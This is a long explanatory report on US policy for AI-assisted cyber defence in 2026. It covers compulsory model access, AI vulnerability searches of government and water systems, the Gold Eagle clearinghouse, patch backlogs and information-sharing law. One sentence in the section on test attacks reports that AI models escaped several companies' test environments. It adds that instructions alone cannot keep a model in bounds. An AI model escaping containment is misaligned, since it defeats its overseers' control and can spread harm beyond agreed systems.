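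### Arguments over compulsion

Speed is a good reason to keep the programme voluntary. Officials and companies can change an agreement in weeks, while Congress may take years to amend a law, and models have overtaken some hacking tests within months. But a law does not have to specify the tests. Warner's bill would write the duty to give access into law and require the board to revise its methods periodically.

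Defenders of the voluntary approach can also argue that it encourages candour. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and Anthropic has offered to lend staff. A company facing fines might let its lawyers decide what to hand over and provide only what the law required. This seems right, but since June developers have had a penalty to fear without knowing what would trigger it. In August Sen. Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden.

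Concern for innovation is a stronger objection to Warner's bill, whose definition is so broad that a small laboratory might have to register a model that is harmless until someone modifies it. State laws add to the burden. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* that a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces the states' separate rules. A coalition including ARI and Consumer Reports wants states to remain free to go further. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), the coalition said Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

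The coalition's best argument for a mandatory scheme is that it would cover more developers. Voluntary commitments, it wrote, "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and the company that declines a test may be the one that most needs it. A law would cover an American developer that refused, which the order cannot do. It could not make a laboratory in Beijing send its weights to the NSA, though it could penalise the laboratory's business in the United States.

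Compulsory access would be a small burden for the leading developers, because they already share their models and 21 days is a short wait. A power to block releases is riskier, since officials could use it to punish a critic or protect a favourite. But the administration has already taken a model off the market without a published standard or a hearing. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it follows a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Warner's bill would not create such a process. It leaves export controls alone, so the Commerce Department could send the same letter to a developer that had met every requirement in the bill.

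## How AI models are used to search government and infrastructure systems

Defenders can use a capable AI model to read a program's source code, scan a network from outside, or attack a working system under agreed rules. Reading code cannot interrupt service, but a scan occasionally does. An attack on a working system easily can, so it needs the most supervision and the clearest permission.

### Reading source code

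The defender gives the model a copy of the program on an isolated computer. The model reads the files, picks out places where a mistake looks likely and writes inputs meant to trigger it. If the program crashes, there is probably a real fault. Some flaws, such as a missing permission check, cause no crash, so the model has to demonstrate them another way, for example by opening an administrator's file from an ordinary account.

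People then check whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and whether someone has already reported it. They also have to write or review the patch and make sure it breaks nothing else. False alarms waste their time. The search can also miss weaknesses, because the running system may use an older version of the code or have a default password that appears nowhere in it. Many operators don't have the code. A water utility, for example, can't read the software inside its pump controllers, so it depends on the manufacturer to search it.

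Federal officials first discussed having CISA scan agencies' public-facing systems with Anthropic's Mythos. CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in June, but the National Cyber Director's office had not set clear rules for using it, according to Defense One (2026). In the first reported use, CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team was running Mythos on federal code repositories by early July. *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026) bases this account on a Reuters story that cited three unnamed sources. Neither CISA nor Anthropic commented.

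### Scanning from outside

A scanner sends messages to a network's public addresses, records which programs respond, and compares their apparent versions with a list of known flaws. Ordinary software has done this cheaply for decades. An AI model can help interpret the results. For example, it might find that a forgotten test website shares a login system with payroll, or identify which of 400 warnings an attacker could use.

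People have to supply the network addresses and confirm who owns them, because an out-of-date list can send the scanner to a computer that belongs to someone else. They also have to check the results, since some programs still show an old version number after a patch and the scanner can mistake them for vulnerable ones. A scan from outside the network reveals little about the systems behind a firewall.

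CISA's free Cyber Hygiene service has worked this way since long before the order. State and local governments and infrastructure operators can enrol, and CISA then scans their public addresses and sends a weekly report. Nearly 7,800 infrastructure organisations had enrolled by August 2024. Scanning is mandatory for civilian federal agencies, which *BOD 19-02* required in 2019 to stop blocking CISA's scanners and to report changes to their public addresses within five working days. A later directive, explained in CISA's *BOD 23-01* guidance, required agencies to also search their own networks from inside, listing their devices every seven days and checking them for flaws every 14.

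### Attacking a working network

In a controlled attack, often called a red-team exercise, the model tries to break in and move from one machine to the next, as it does on evaluators' simulated networks. This can reveal a chain of small weaknesses that a scanner would list separately and rank as minor.

Before a test attack, people agree on which systems it covers, when it may run and who can stop it. They need someone who understands both the service and the computers. Kathy Hsu, in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), describes an exercise in which an analyst spots a stolen login but doesn't know who can approve disabling it. She also recommends repeating the attack after each repair, because a closed repair ticket doesn't prove that the repair worked.

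A test attack may interrupt a service or expose private records. It may also spread beyond the agreed systems. This became a more serious worry after models escaped from several companies' test environments in the summer of 2026. Testers need technical barriers because telling a model to stay within bounds is not enough. These barriers are harder to build around a working hospital network than around a simulation, because the hospital has to stay connected to its laboratories, suppliers and insurers.

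### Whose permission is needed

Federal law makes it a crime to access a computer without the owner's authorisation, even with good intentions. Section 4 of the order, according to the text on the White House website, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into public or private systems.

CISA can issue binding operational directives that require civilian federal agencies to allow its scans and fix the vulnerabilities found. The Secretary of War has authority over military networks, and the NSA director can issue directives for national security systems. None of these powers applies to state governments, towns or private companies.

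CISA can examine the parts of a private operator's systems that are exposed to the public internet, but it needs consent to go further. Since 2021 it has been able to subpoena an internet provider to identify the owner of vulnerable infrastructure equipment. It can then warn the owner, who may ignore the warning. The operator's consent may not cover every system involved, because a contractor could own the remote connection and a cloud company could own the servers.

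### Directives and services since June 2026

Section 2(c) of the order gave CISA until July 2 to issue directives for civilian agencies and widen access to defensive tools. Soon after Trump signed the order, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency would give federal agencies access to an AI platform by the end of the week and issue directives on managing flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He did not name the platform in the reported remarks.

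The main directive came on June 10. CISA (2026) announced Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires agencies to repair the riskiest flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. The notice does not mention the order, but the directive matches what Andersen had promised. Agencies must weigh four things:

- whether the affected machine is exposed, for example to the internet
- whether attackers are already using the flaw
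- whether they could automate the attack
- how much control a successful attack would give them

Smith (2026) reported in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that agencies must patch the most urgent flaws within three days. The 2019 directive had allowed 15 days for critical flaws. In some cases, agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before they installed the patch. They must still allow Cyber Hygiene scans and now must also confirm their public internet addresses every quarter.

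CISA gave AI as one reason for ranking security updates by risk. It expected more flaws to be found and attackers to exploit them sooner, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Ranking by risk is sensible if AI finds flaws faster than agencies can fix them. But the directive covers installing updates, so it does little for a newly discovered flaw that has no update yet. It also does not bind federal contractors directly. Agencies have to review their contracts with the companies that run systems for them, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

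Federal agencies now face short deadlines for dealing with software flaws. In *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on Tuesday, October 27, that agencies had two days left to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

CISA had not issued a directive devoted to industrial control systems by early October. *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) reported that a coalition of security firms and infrastructure operators had asked for one. The coalition wants each agency to name an official responsible for this equipment, which often belongs clearly to neither the IT department nor the building managers. The General Services Administration alone owns or leases about 8,000 properties, many with networked heating or power controls. CISA has no complete picture of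 them, and an AI model can't search equipment that nobody has listed. In September, government auditors found that most civilian agencies had not met 2023 requirements for securing such devices.

CISA's help for outside operators shrank during the same months. It dropped six free assessments, including the Cyber Resilience Review, because of workload concerns, according to *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026). Tatyana Bolton, who heads the coalition that wants the new directive, said "severe budget cuts" had left CISA with little choice. The scanning service was separate from these assessments, but a scan doesn't replace a person who visits and asks how the plant would run if its computers failed.

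### Evidence that AI finds real flaws

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the best-controlled test. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. DARPA planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs, so it could count how many the systems missed. A patch had to remove the flaw without breaking the program.

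The systems found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The average task cost about $152. These totals combine the work of all seven teams, so no single system did this well, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Even so, the systems did much better than in the semi-final a year earlier, when they found 37 percent.

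Under an order from President Biden, CISA tested how well AI security tools found software flaws and sent the results to the White House, according to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024).

AI models found many more flaws in 2026. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 22 security flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6, then 271 found by Mythos Preview in a single release in April. This is strong evidence because Mozilla maintains the software, employs security engineers, and judged the flaws worth fixing.

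In Anthropic's wider search of open-source software, reviewers confirmed about nine in ten of the findings they checked, but by late May maintainers had patched only about 14 percent of the serious flaws the company had reported to them. The figure was low more because maintainers were short of time and the reports were recent than because the findings were poor.

CISA has published no comparable figures for its searches of federal code. Nearly all the public evidence concerns source code, where a defender can test a finding on a copy. It is good evidence that AI finds flaws in the software that governments and utilities use, but it doesn't show how much safer an AI-assisted scan makes a particular town or hospital.

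### An illustrative search of a small water utility

Suppose a town of 4,000 people has a water plant with one full-time operator. A 22-year-old programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, runs the two pumps that fill the water tower. An outside contractor maintains the controller through a cellular modem.

The invented town's problems are common. Tom Dobbins, who heads the water industry's centre for sharing threat information, named exposed equipment, vulnerable controllers and insecure contractor connections among the sector's biggest weaknesses (Starks, 2026, *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks*). In August 2026, federal agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against a widely used family of Siemens controllers (Starks, 2026, *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors*).

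The town manager consents to the test by signing an agreement with a security team. The agreement lists the addresses the team may scan, the hours it may work and the operator's telephone number. The contractor also signs, because it owns the modem. The agreement forbids the team from sending any test messages to the working controller.

The team slowly scans the modem's public address. It finds a login page and sees that the modem passes some messages from the internet straight to the controller, then stops.

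The search stops because a scan can disturb old control equipment. Many times a second, a pump controller reads the water level, runs its program and sets the pumps. It has little processing power to spare, and a burst of unexpected messages can make it freeze. Many older controllers also obey any correctly formed command without checking who sent it, so a careless test might stop a pump.

In 2005, David Duggan and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories collected real cases in which network scans and security tests had disrupted industrial systems. In one, a simple scan to see which machines would respond caused a nine-foot robotic arm to swing. In another, a scan froze a chip factory's control system and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In a third, a tester hired to examine a gas company's office network strayed into its control system and locked it up, which left the company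 unable to send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

Inside the plant, the team attaches a device that copies network traffic without sending any. An AI model analyzes the recording, the equipment manuals and a backup of the controller's program. It lists the devices, compares them with published warnings and reports that anyone who can reach the controller may be able to raise the level at which the pumps shut off. The operator checks the list against the labels inside the cabinets, in case the model has misidentified something.

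**Confirmation.** The contractor has an identical spare controller on a workbench. The model writes a command that changes the shut-off level, and the spare accepts it without a password. Without a spare, the team could treat the flaw as probable, or wait to test it until a planned shutdown, when the operator could run the pumps by hand.

Attacks on infrastructure are a realistic danger. In January 2024, a Russian hacking group got into the control systems of water utilities in three small Texas towns, as Virginia Wright told a House committee. Storage tanks overflowed, losing tens of thousands of gallons of water.

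There is no patch because the manufacturer stopped supporting this controller years ago. Even a supported controller can be hard to patch, since the operator has to stop the process to install the update, and replacement parts may no longer be on sale if the update fails. The fault is also part of this controller's design. Neither the controller nor the equipment that communicates with it can check a password, so the town would have to replace both.

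The team works around the flaw instead. It takes the modem off the public internet and gives the contractor an encrypted connection with a second login step. The operator switches this connection on only when needed. A firewall lets commands through only from the operator's computer. The operator also turns a key on the controller to block remote changes to its program. An electrician wires a float switch directly to the pumps' power supply, so that they stop when the tank is full whatever the controller does.

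The team then scans the public address again to check that the controller no longer responds. It also tries the command from the town's office network to a spare controller behind the new firewall, which blocks it. The old controller still has its flaw, and the town puts a replacement in next year's budget. CISA cannot order a town to replace anything, but it has more power over federal agencies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate* describes a directive CISA issued earlier in 2026 on network-edge devices that no longer get updates.

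The model saved the team several days of reading. Nearly everything that made the water supply safer required someone to visit the plant.

### What small operators have been offered

Of the small operators that the order names, water utilities in Texas have had the most substantial offer of help so far. On August 31 the White House announced Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in which security and technology companies volunteer their services. According to CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector*, utilities can get test attacks, AI tools and help strengthening their systems. CISA is a federal partner, but the pilot came out of the National Cyber Director's plans under an earlier cybersecurity strategy, so it is not clearly a product of section 2(c).

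Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) lists 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and the industrial security specialist Dragos. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* promises both assessments and "hands-on remediation support". The town in the example would need the remediation support most. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, and the announcement did not specify how many could take part.

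The pilot followed attacks on about 30 water systems in 12 states, which Texas governor Greg Abbott attributed to hackers backed by Iran. Cybersecurity Dive noted in September that no hack of a US water utility is known to have harmed anyone's health. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the government would learn what worked in one state and then expand it, and he rejected the idea of just giving utilities money.

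Rural hospitals in South Carolina got a similar offer in late October. Project Lifeline 250 will give them free cybersecurity help, according to DiMolfetta's *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* (2026). Neither pilot covers community banks, but a bank can enrol in CISA's free scanning or apply for one of the restricted models that developers offer to defenders. In May, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The model is useful to a bank with its own security engineers, but most small banks would need an outside firm to run it.

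DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project that grew out of a hacker convention, plans to pay security companies to protect rural water systems and is seeking charitable grants. Its founder thinks the federal government will eventually have to step in (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*). In testimony to Congress, Nicole Tisdale recommended that the Environmental Protection Agency develop AI tools for small utilities. She also proposed "circuit riders", experts who would travel from one rural system to the next.

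Representative Josh Gottheimer's AI Cyber Defense Act, which has Republican and Democratic co-sponsors, would have CISA buy AI services and let infrastructure operators use them for free, with technical help. Small, rural and publicly owned operators would get priority. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) reports that the bill would authorise $100 million from 2027 to 2031, though Congress would still have to provide the money. If the full amount were divided equally among the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, with nothing for hospitals or banks, each would get about $2,000 over five years.

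## How the Gold Eagle clearinghouse handles reported flaws

A flaw in one utility's software usually affects everyone else who runs the same product. If the finder tells only that utility, the others stay exposed, and several teams may spend weeks finding the same flaw. The order created a clearinghouse to deal with both problems. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, and housed it in the Treasury.

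At the launch, a senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle was already taking in and validating flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The official also described a team of industry and government engineers who would rank the flaws and fix them. The administration was still building the system to pass information about flaws, without leaks, to the people who needed it. The White House release gave no figures for reports received or flaws fixed, and the government does not appear to have published any since.

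### VINCE, not VINTS

Several news reports called the clearinghouse's platform VINTS. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* described it as a new platform called the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, which officials had developed with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). SEI's own documentation, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE)*, shortens the same name to VINCE. Reporters on the press call probably misheard the abbreviation, since VINCE and VINTS sound alike.

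VINCE also predates Gold Eagle. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group within SEI, has helped software makers and people who find flaws deal with them privately since 1988. It did this by email until 2020, when the VINCE website replaced that process, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The new part is the Gold Eagle software, which takes in AI-generated reports in bulk and sends selected ones to VINCE. CISA described a similar process in August, in which Gold Eagle does the initial sorting and removes duplicates, and reports that qualify open a case in VINCE (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026).

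CISA has also been preparing VINCE-NT, its own replacement for VINCE. According to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, VINCE-NT has a launch date of September 17, and people must use it for all reports to CISA after November 17. The older VINCE stays open for people who want CERT/CC's help. CISA probably planned the replacement before the order, because it first gave notice of plans for a disclosure platform in October 2024, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves CISA CVD Program ICR* (2026).

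The government has not said how many people work on Gold Eagle or, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, who runs it from day to day. SEI is a federally funded research centre sponsored by the Pentagon. Such centres generally may not compete with private companies, so companies can more easily trust them with secrets. But Katie Moussouris, who heads the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts, and that without more of them, reports could wait weeks or months for review. CISA has also been losing experienced staff. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee its tracking of software flaws, was due to start a new job in November, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (2026).

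### From report to repair

Suppose a bank's security team uses an AI model to check the open-source software the bank depends on, then sends Gold Eagle a batch of findings. One concerns a library that unpacks compressed files. A malformed file can make the library write outside its own memory, which might let an attacker run programs on the machine. Officials have not published a full procedure, so parts of the sequence below are based on CERT/CC's and CISA's established practice.

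The report has to contain enough detail for someone else to reproduce the flaw. On CERT/CC's ordinary form, the finder gives the product and version, a technical description, the conditions an attacker would need, what the attacker would gain and how they discovered the flaw. The finder also includes a proof of concept if possible, which here would be the malformed file. The finder may use a pseudonym.

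Gold Eagle then looks for duplicates. Another company may have reported the same flaw earlier with a different file and description, so comparing the wording isn't enough. Running both files to see whether the library fails at the same faulty line is more reliable. A duplicate can still be useful, for instance if it shows that an older version is affected too.

To validate the flaw, an engineer runs the file on a clean copy of the current version. The engineer also checks whether an attacker could get such a file to the library, since the programs that use it may reject malformed files first. How much help developers need with this is disputed. In May, Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) described a flood of worthless AI-written submissions. By August, Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, thought the worry about validation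 was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had learned to use Mythos and similar models well. Both views can be right, since anyone with a cheap chatbot can still send bad reports even if skilled teams with strong models send good ones.

CERT/CC and CISA rank flaws with a shared method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. They answer a series of questions about each flaw, such as whether attackers are already using it, to decide how urgently to act instead of giving it a score. CISA's June directive to civilian agencies uses much the same questions. For the bank's finding, the number of products that contain the library would probably matter a great deal. How Gold Eagle's AI weighs these factors is not public.

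The coordinator next tells the library's maintainers about the flaw privately, through a VINCE case that companies using the library can join. The maintainers write a patch or check someone else's, and everyone tries to agree on a release date. Gold Eagle cannot order the maintainers to fix anything or meet a deadline. K&L Gates warns that Gold Eagle's priorities may conflict with companies' own schedules for repairing and disclosing flaws.

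The experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive thought the clearinghouse could help most with distributing fixes. A hospital may not know that its scanner contains a flawed software library. In 2021, after attackers began exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected products. Gold Eagle could tell operators which products to update and suggest a workaround for machines they can't patch. It could also publicise patches that users have written for old versions that the original developers no longer support.

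### Deconflicting scans

The order also tells the clearinghouse to "deconflict" scanning, using a military term for keeping friendly forces out of each other's way. The senior official said this meant not wasting resources by scanning for or fixing the same flaws. If CISA, the NSA and a large bank all plan to search the compression library, one of them could search it and share the results while the others search something else.

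Some overlap is useful, because two models may notice different mistakes in the same code. A bigger limit on preventing overlap is that researchers around the world will keep searching whatever they like. "Deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent", Moussouris said. She thought coordinating the government agencies' own scanning was a more realistic aim.

### The public catalogues

Gold Eagle and VINCE hold reports that are mostly still private. Once a flaw becomes public, defenders usually follow it through three catalogues.

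| Catalogue | Which flaws it lists | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| CVE list | Publicly disclosed flaws | A number that everyone can use for the same flaw |
| National Vulnerability Database | Flaws from the CVE list | Details from NIST, such as severity scores |
| CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list | Flaws that attackers have used | Repair deadlines for civilian federal agencies |

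The flaw in the compression library would normally get a CVE number before its release date, and the public entry would appear with the patch or soon after. CISA would add the flaw to its KEV list only if attackers used it. Help Net Security's *CISA’s new KEV nomination form opens reporting to vendors and researchers* explains that an entry needs a CVE number, confirmed exploitation and guidance on fixing the flaw. CISA started the list in November 2021. After criticism that it was slow to add flaws, it began taking nominations from outsiders in 2026.

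The clearinghouse doesn't replace the catalogues, and it could make them busier. In May, American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reported that AI-found flaws were overwhelming the CVE system and lowering the quality of its data. At a forum on July 30, participants told the CVE Program (2026) that higher volumes were adding work at every stage, including assigning numbers. Better reports from Gold Eagle could reduce some of that work. Gold Eagle's exact relationship with CISA's list and the National Vulnerability Database was still developing when the law firm Steptoe reviewed the launch.

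Existing disclosure programmes also continue. CISA wants people with a single conventional report to keep using the ordinary disclosure route, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The day after the launch, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide for companies that want to receive reports themselves. Most finders will still go to the software's developers first. Lorenc expects them to use the clearinghouse when a flaw needs national coordination.

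Industry has built its own hubs. IBM and Red Hat run Lightwell, the Linux Foundation has Akrites, and Chainguard has Athena. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, thinks these make a new federal body unnecessary and would rather the government restaff CISA. Lorenc, who runs one of the hubs, hopes to work with Gold Eagle but expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

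### Why repair is the bottleneck

Suppose the clearinghouse receives 1,000 reports a week. If 30 percent are duplicates, 700 distinct reports remain. If 60 percent of those are valid, there are 420 real flaws. If developers fix 150 a week, the backlog grows by 270 a week and reaches 14,040 after a year.

More discovery makes the backlog grow faster. With 2,000 reports a week and the same percentages, there would be 840 real flaws a week and the backlog would grow by 690. Removing duplicates more quickly would save reviewers' time but leave the same number of flaws to fix. Even at the original rate of reports, developers would have to fix 420 flaws a week to stop the backlog growing, nearly three times as many as before.

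The main criticism of Gold Eagle is that it risks "optimizing the wrong bottleneck", in the words of Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who nonetheless called it "directionally right" (Muncaster, 2026, *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*). Krell said every security team he had worked with already had more repairs than it could finish, even before AI added to them. CISA's list of exploited flaws has more than 1,600 entries, and he noted that federal agencies were missing deadlines even for those. Justin Beals, the founder of the compliance firm Strike Graph, added that organisations often have not clearly decided who must patch what by when.

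A backlog can grow without software getting worse, because the flaws were there before anyone reported them. Knowing about them gives defenders a chance to act, but attackers with similar models may find them too while the reports wait in a queue.

The government wants the most dangerous flaws fixed first. At the Black Hat security conference in August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization", and CISA has advised organisations to automate their ranking wherever they can. Ranking helps more than the size of the backlog suggests. Suppose 42 of the 420 flaws are truly dangerous and developers can fix 150. If they chose at random, they would fix about 15 of the dangerous ones. With a perfect ranking, they could fix all 42 and 108 others. The backlog would grow by 270 either way, but with a perfect ranking none of those 270 would be truly dangerous.

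Real rankings contain errors. If this one left eight of the 42 dangerous flaws near the bottom of the queue every week, more than 400 would pile up in a year. A minor flaw can also become important later, if an attacker finds a way to combine it with another. In this example, a flaw counts as fixed once the developers finish a patch. Every organisation that uses the product, such as a hospital or water company, then has to add the patch to its own queue and install it. Microsoft alone fixed a record 570 flaws in its July update, as Infosecurity Magazine reported the day after Gold Eagle's launch.

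Ranking therefore reduces the harm from a shortage of repair work but does not end it. The engineers the White House described could add some capacity if they write patches as well as sort reports, but their number is not public. Krell wants the government to pay for repairs and give infrastructure operators direct technical help, according to CPO Magazine's *New White House AI Platform to Foster Public-Private Coordination on Security Vulnerabilities*. The order provided no new money for either.

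### Volunteer maintainers

The shortage is worst in open-source software. Companies build free code into commercial products, often without recording where. The volunteers who maintain that code have no obligation to those companies and can ignore vulnerability reports, including federal ones. Some maintainers were already struggling to keep up with Anthropic's reports in May.

Maintainers spend nearly as much effort on bad reports as on good ones, because they have to investigate a convincing report before rejecting it. Bad reports also drive away good researchers. One experienced researcher told Help Net Security he would stop sending original work to the reward programmes of certain companies that could not tell him from people with no credibility. Volunteer projects usually can't hire staff to sort the reports, as large companies can.

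At Gold Eagle's launch, a White House official promised "full support" for open-source maintainers. The clearinghouse could provide it by filtering out bad reports and combining duplicates, so that a maintainer gets one confirmed report instead of twelve doubtful ones. Moussouris thought this would have "real value if it is executed well". A tested patch would help even more, though maintainers would still have to review it because they will be responsible for the code long after its author has moved on. If the clearinghouse only passes on reports faster, it will add to their work. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that the government and most companies still lack the basic internal processes that a disclosure programme needs.

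### When a patch causes harm

Releasing a patch can help attackers, who study it to find the flaw. If the new version of the compression library checks a file's stated size, for example, an attacker knows to try a false size on machines that still run the old version. With AI, finding a flaw this way can take minutes. Open-source projects usually develop in public, so attackers may even see the repair before companies have added it to their products. Coordinators therefore try to have everyone release their updates together.

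Waiting isn't safe either, because attackers may already know about the flaw. In March, the security firm Mandiant estimated that exploits appeared an average of seven days before patches. In September, attackers were exploiting flaws in Citrix's NetScaler, which manages traffic to company networks. Kapko (2026) reports in *Citrix patches actively exploited NetScaler zero-days after a weekend of unofficial warnings* that unofficial warnings circulated for a weekend before Citrix released patches, and that the official warning came too late for some customers.

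A patch can also break the system it is meant to protect. Even if each patch rarely does, installing many makes trouble likely. If every patch has a 0.5 percent chance of causing an outage, an organisation that installs 100 a month has about a 39 percent chance of at least one outage. With 300 a month, the chance is about 78 percent. Hurried testing would increase the risk.

A run of failures in November 2026 drew attention to this risk. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed around the world. On Friday, November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide, its longest such stop since September 11, 2001. Over the next few days, customers of several large banks had trouble reaching their accounts, Apple's online services faltered and a classified NSA network went down, according to *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026).

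The administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws found by AI, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks also blamed rushed fixes. Officials did not blame rushed fixes for every outage. Microsoft cited a failed server upgrade and said AI was not the cause, and the aviation agency's problem was a network fault. None of these accounts connects an outage to a patch that Gold Eagle handled.

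Old equipment and years of underinvestment may explain much of the rest. Whittaker (2026) favours that explanation in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* and suggests that people may also be paying more attention to outages. Patching is a plausible cause of some of the failures, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it caused the cluster.

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* that former security officials nevertheless warned that pressure to patch quickly makes downtime more likely if staff are careless. The usual precaution is to install a patch on a few machines, watch them for a day and keep a way to undo the change. CISA gives civilian agencies three days to patch the most urgent flaws, so this test takes up a third of the time allowed.

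## How the programme relates to existing cyber intelligence sharing

Gold Eagle depends on companies volunteering what they know about flaws, which exposes them to legal risks. A customer might sue a company for revealing data, a regulator might use the report against it, and competitors who share information might be accused of colluding. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce these risks. At Gold Eagle's launch in July 2026, a senior official told reporters that the law made the clearinghouse possible and that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged", according to The Record. The law was then due to expire in September, but Congress has since extended it to December 11.

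### How the 2015 law works

The law allows companies to share two kinds of information with each other and with the federal government, even if other laws would forbid it, as long as they do so to protect computers or data.

One kind is the cyber threat indicator, which is information necessary to describe or identify a threat. The law's list includes security vulnerabilities, signs that someone is probing a network, ways to defeat a security control, tricks that get an employee to let an attacker in, and the harm an incident has caused. Because the information must be "necessary", the definition doesn't cover everything on an attacked machine. It covers the internet address the malicious software came from, but usually not the customer records stored on the machine.

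The other kind is the defensive measure, which detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability. Examples are a firewall rule, a pattern that antivirus software uses to recognise malware, and a patch. The definition excludes anything that damages or breaks into someone else's system without consent, so a company cannot use the law to justify hacking its attackers.

Companies that follow the law's rules get several protections:

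- **Lawsuits.** Courts must dismiss a case against a company for sharing or receiving covered information, or for monitoring its own network.
- **Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange indicators and defensive measures and help each other deal with threats. They still may not fix prices or divide up customers.
- **Public records.** Federal and state agencies do not have to release the information when someone files a records request. Sharing it with the federal government also does not waive legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of a company's dealings with its lawyers.
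- **Regulators.** Federal, state and local agencies may not use the information to take enforcement action over a company's lawful activities, though it can inform new rules on cybersecurity.

In return, a company must check what it shares and remove any personal information it knows is there that isn't directly related to the threat. Privacy was one of the main worries when Congress debated the law. Recent inspector general reviews have not found anyone sharing personal information in violation of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

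To be protected against lawsuits when it shares with the government, a company generally also has to use a process run by the Department of Homeland Security, which in practice means CISA's automated exchange, web forms or email. Exceptions cover follow-up messages about information the company has already shared, and a regulated company discussing a threat with its own federal regulator. A company that sends an indicator directly to another agency keeps the public-records exemption and the limits on regulators but can lose the protection against lawsuits. This condition matters for Gold Eagle because the White House put the clearinghouse in the Treasury.

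Sharing under the law is voluntary, and a company that receives a warning has no new legal duty to act on it. A separate 2022 law will require many infrastructure operators to report serious incidents and ransom payments. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the implementing rule, which the White House has been reviewing since October 1, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Even once in force, the rule will bring Gold Eagle few reports, because an unexploited flaw is not an incident.

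### The existing channels

American companies and agencies were exchanging warnings long before the order, through channels that mostly serve one industry or one kind of recipient.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it mainly carries | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
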